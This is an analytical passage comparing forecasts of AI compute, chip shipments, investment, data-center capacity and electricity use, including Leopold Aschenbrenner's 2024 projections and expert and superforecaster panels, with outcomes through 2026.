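The forecasters' own estimates of the chance of transformative AI were much lower than the model's. The model gave a 53% chance by 2070 with superforecasters' inputs and 65% with experts' inputs. When a later survey asked them directly, superforecasters gave 3.75% and experts 16%. The survey defined transformative AI by a year in which world output exceeds its previous high by more than 15%, which may explain part of the gap, because the model does not use economic growth.

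### Aschenbrenner's forecasts of June 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had not worked in the chip industry, published some of the most explicit compute forecasts of the AI boom in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that the largest training cluster would keep growing about threefold a year and that total AI investment would double every year. He called the results back-of-the-envelope calculations.

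| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips shipped in 2024 | 5–10 million H100-equivalents | 5.3 million |
| AI chips shipped in 2026 | tens of millions | about 22 million by the end of September |
| AI chips' share of TSMC's most advanced wafers | 5–10% in 2024, 25% in 2026 | about 12% of advanced dies in 2025 |
| Largest cluster in 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 0.95 gigawatts in June |
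| AI's share of US electricity in 2026 | 5% | roughly 3–5% |
| AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | nearly $1 trillion |
| Largest cluster in 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 2.3 gigawatts planned for May 2028 |

The electricity outcome is a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimates from import data that 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The calculation applies that share to the 30 to 40 gigawatts that all AI chips sold so far would draw, and allows for chips not yet installed. The cluster figures also come from Epoch AI and include the power of the computing equipment but not cooling. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as its owner, so no single developer has all of it for a training run. Amazon's Indiana campus, which only Anthropic uses, had 0.91 gigawatts by March.

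Aschenbrenner rounded his cluster sizes to powers of ten, so "1 gigawatt" would have looked right for anything from about half a gigawatt to two gigawatts. Still, most of his figures for 2026 were close. He clearly missed on investment, which he underestimated by a factor of nearly two. He expected it to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, and it is reaching that level about a year early.

People inside the industry mostly forecast less than Aschenbrenner did. In December 2023, AMD forecast a $400 billion accelerator market in 2027. Aschenbrenner estimated that this implied over $700 billion of total AI spending. The same conversion puts AMD's path at about $400 billion for 2026, a fifth below his own forecast. TSMC expected its AI revenue to grow by nearly 50% a year, which he called glacial, and its 2025 AI revenue was 2.3 times that forecast. At the start of 2025, with six more months of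 information than Aschenbrenner had, analysts' consensus forecast for hyperscalers' 2026 capex was about $314 billion. The October plans that Fitzgerald adds up total $720–740 billion.

Aschenbrenner's forecast can also be compared with those of analysts who follow Nvidia. He expected Nvidia to receive about $100 billion of roughly $150 billion of AI investment in 2024. If that two-thirds share had held, his path would imply about $180 billion of data-center revenue for Nvidia in 2025 and $330 billion in 2026. Actual revenue was $194 billion in fiscal 2026, or 1.06 times the implied figure, and will probably be about $390 billion in fiscal 2027, or 1.17 times the implied figure. In late May 2024, analysts expected $144 billion for fiscal 2026, and actual revenue was 1.35 times that. Aschenbrenner did not publish the implied Nvidia figures himself, and assuming a different share would change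 the result.

At least one industry forecast from those months has held up. Mission Critical's *AI to triple hyperscale data center capacity in 6 years* reported that Synergy Research Group expected total hyperscale capacity to triple by about 2030, or grow roughly 20% a year. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the essays against later events, cites an S&P Global finding that data centers' demand for grid power grew 22% in 2025. The two measures differ, but they suggest that a conventional forecast of total data-center power was about right for the first year, when AI was still a small part of that total.

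Aschenbrenner was less successful at ranking the bottlenecks. He expected power to be the biggest constraint and thought packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be comparatively easy to expand. But memory makers could not expand quickly, and their prices rose several-fold in 2026. In January of that year, cloud companies told TSMC that a shortage of its chips was holding them back, not electricity. Someone who knew how long a memory fab takes to build might have ranked the constraints better, though the memory makers' own experts at WSTS did not foresee the price rise either.

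### What forecasting panels expected

In the XPT tournament, the median expert forecast that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $60 million, which was too low but closer than the superforecasters' figure. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds the same pattern for four AI benchmarks. On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to the results that AI systems achieved, and superforecasters had given 9.7%.

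The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which covered subjects from AI to climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat this rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked how much hyperscale data-center capacity the world would have by the end of 2030, counting sites of 100 megawatts or more. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 92 gigawatts from experts, 86 from superforecasters and 83 from the public. The International Energy Agency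 had counted 36 gigawatts in 2024 and projected 62 to 108 for 2030.

These forecasts can't be scored for another four years, but chip sales give an early check. Chips sold in 2025 need about 10 gigawatts, and Nvidia's forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 imply chips needing at least 32 more. If all of those chips went into large new sites, capacity would be close to 80 gigawatts by early 2028, and construction would then have to slow sharply for the experts to be right. If half went into smaller sites or replaced old equipment, 92 gigawatts would be consistent with construction continuing at about its current pace.

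The panel's electricity forecast looks low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030. Aschenbrenner's extrapolation of the trend gave 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2030. AI now uses roughly 3 to 5%. If the United States kept taking 72% of Nvidia's planned sales and the chips ran at full power, AI's share would rise by two or three percentage points a year and pass 7% around 2028.

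Energy specialists have also had to revise their forecasts. The research group BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American data-center capacity in 2030 by 52% in seven months, to 118 gigawatts, mainly because developers had announced another 101 gigawatts of projects (*Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook*, 2026). S&P Global forecasts 152 gigawatts, up from 62 in March 2026. Both forecasts cover all American data centers, so neither is directly comparable with the panel's figure.

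It is hard to tell whether hardware knowledge helped or hurt any of these forecasts. The published summaries compare experts with superforecasters but don't compare chip specialists with machine-learning researchers. About two thirds of the XPT experts who answered the questions in Hadshar's analysis specialized in AI or in catastrophic risks generally, and the rest came from other fields. Aschenbrenner took some of his chip figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, so hardware specialists deserve part of the credit for his success. Very few forecasters have a checkable record, and the outcomes all come from one boom, in which anyone who expected fast growth did well whatever they knew about chips. A fair test would put the same questions to chip engineers and machine-learning researchers over a period that included a slump.

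Some hardware specialists claim an advantage in forecasting. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim, an AI hardware researcher and forecaster, says that he saw signs of compute's growing importance before Nvidia's share price reflected it. This is his recollection rather than a scored forecast.

### Forecasting a slowdown

Extrapolating a trend takes little expertise and has been hard to beat while the trend lasted. Hardware knowledge should therefore help most when growth is about to slow, and AI timelines are very sensitive to such a slowdown.

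In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that a slowdown would come because OpenAI and Anthropic can take over only a limited share of the world's chips. It thought they could keep quadrupling their compute every year after that only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, from about 2027, but his argument concerns training methods. Developers recently improved their models by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This was cheap at first because they started from a very small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, expanding it another tenfold makes the whole run several times more expensive.

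Epoch AI itself replies that a slowdown would not stop growth in computing power. Companies that stopped raising their spending would still add chips every year, and newer chips would do more per dollar. Suppose chipmakers sell 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 2.5 times the 2025 figure, and spending then stays flat while computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year. Ignoring retired chips, the world's total AI computing power would grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2030. By the end of 2030 it would be six times its 2026 level, against 39 times if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The difference equals about two years of growth at the recent rate.

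A hardware specialist has little advantage in forecasting whether spending will stay flat, since that depends on AI revenue and on lenders. At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, Anthropic's annualized revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. That was a better reason to expect more capital spending than anything in the supply chain.

Specialists have also predicted slowdowns that did not come. The roadmap's engineers expected a "red brick wall" by 2005 and then by 2003, and financial analysts kept expecting AI capital spending to level off. Expertise helps only if the forecaster uses it to check the trend, which the engineers failed to do for clock speeds. Their tables of leakage and power indicated that clock speeds would stall, but they ignored this in their forecast.

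Specialists should be best at forecasting lead times, because few new data-center sites can appear within two years. BloombergNEF now uses a forecast of AI chip sales as an upper bound on data-center growth, according to *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*.

Construction plans imply slower growth in the largest data center's capacity than the recent trend does. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate it would rise from 0.95 gigawatts in June 2026 to about 4.7 in May 2028. In Epoch AI's list of projects, the largest site on that date is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2.3 gigawatts. Plans can also slip. When Good Judgment Open's *How powerful will the largest announced frontier data center be* opened for forecasts, the same campus was due to reach 3.3 gigawatts by 2027. That figure may include cooling, which would explain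 part of the difference in size but not the later date.
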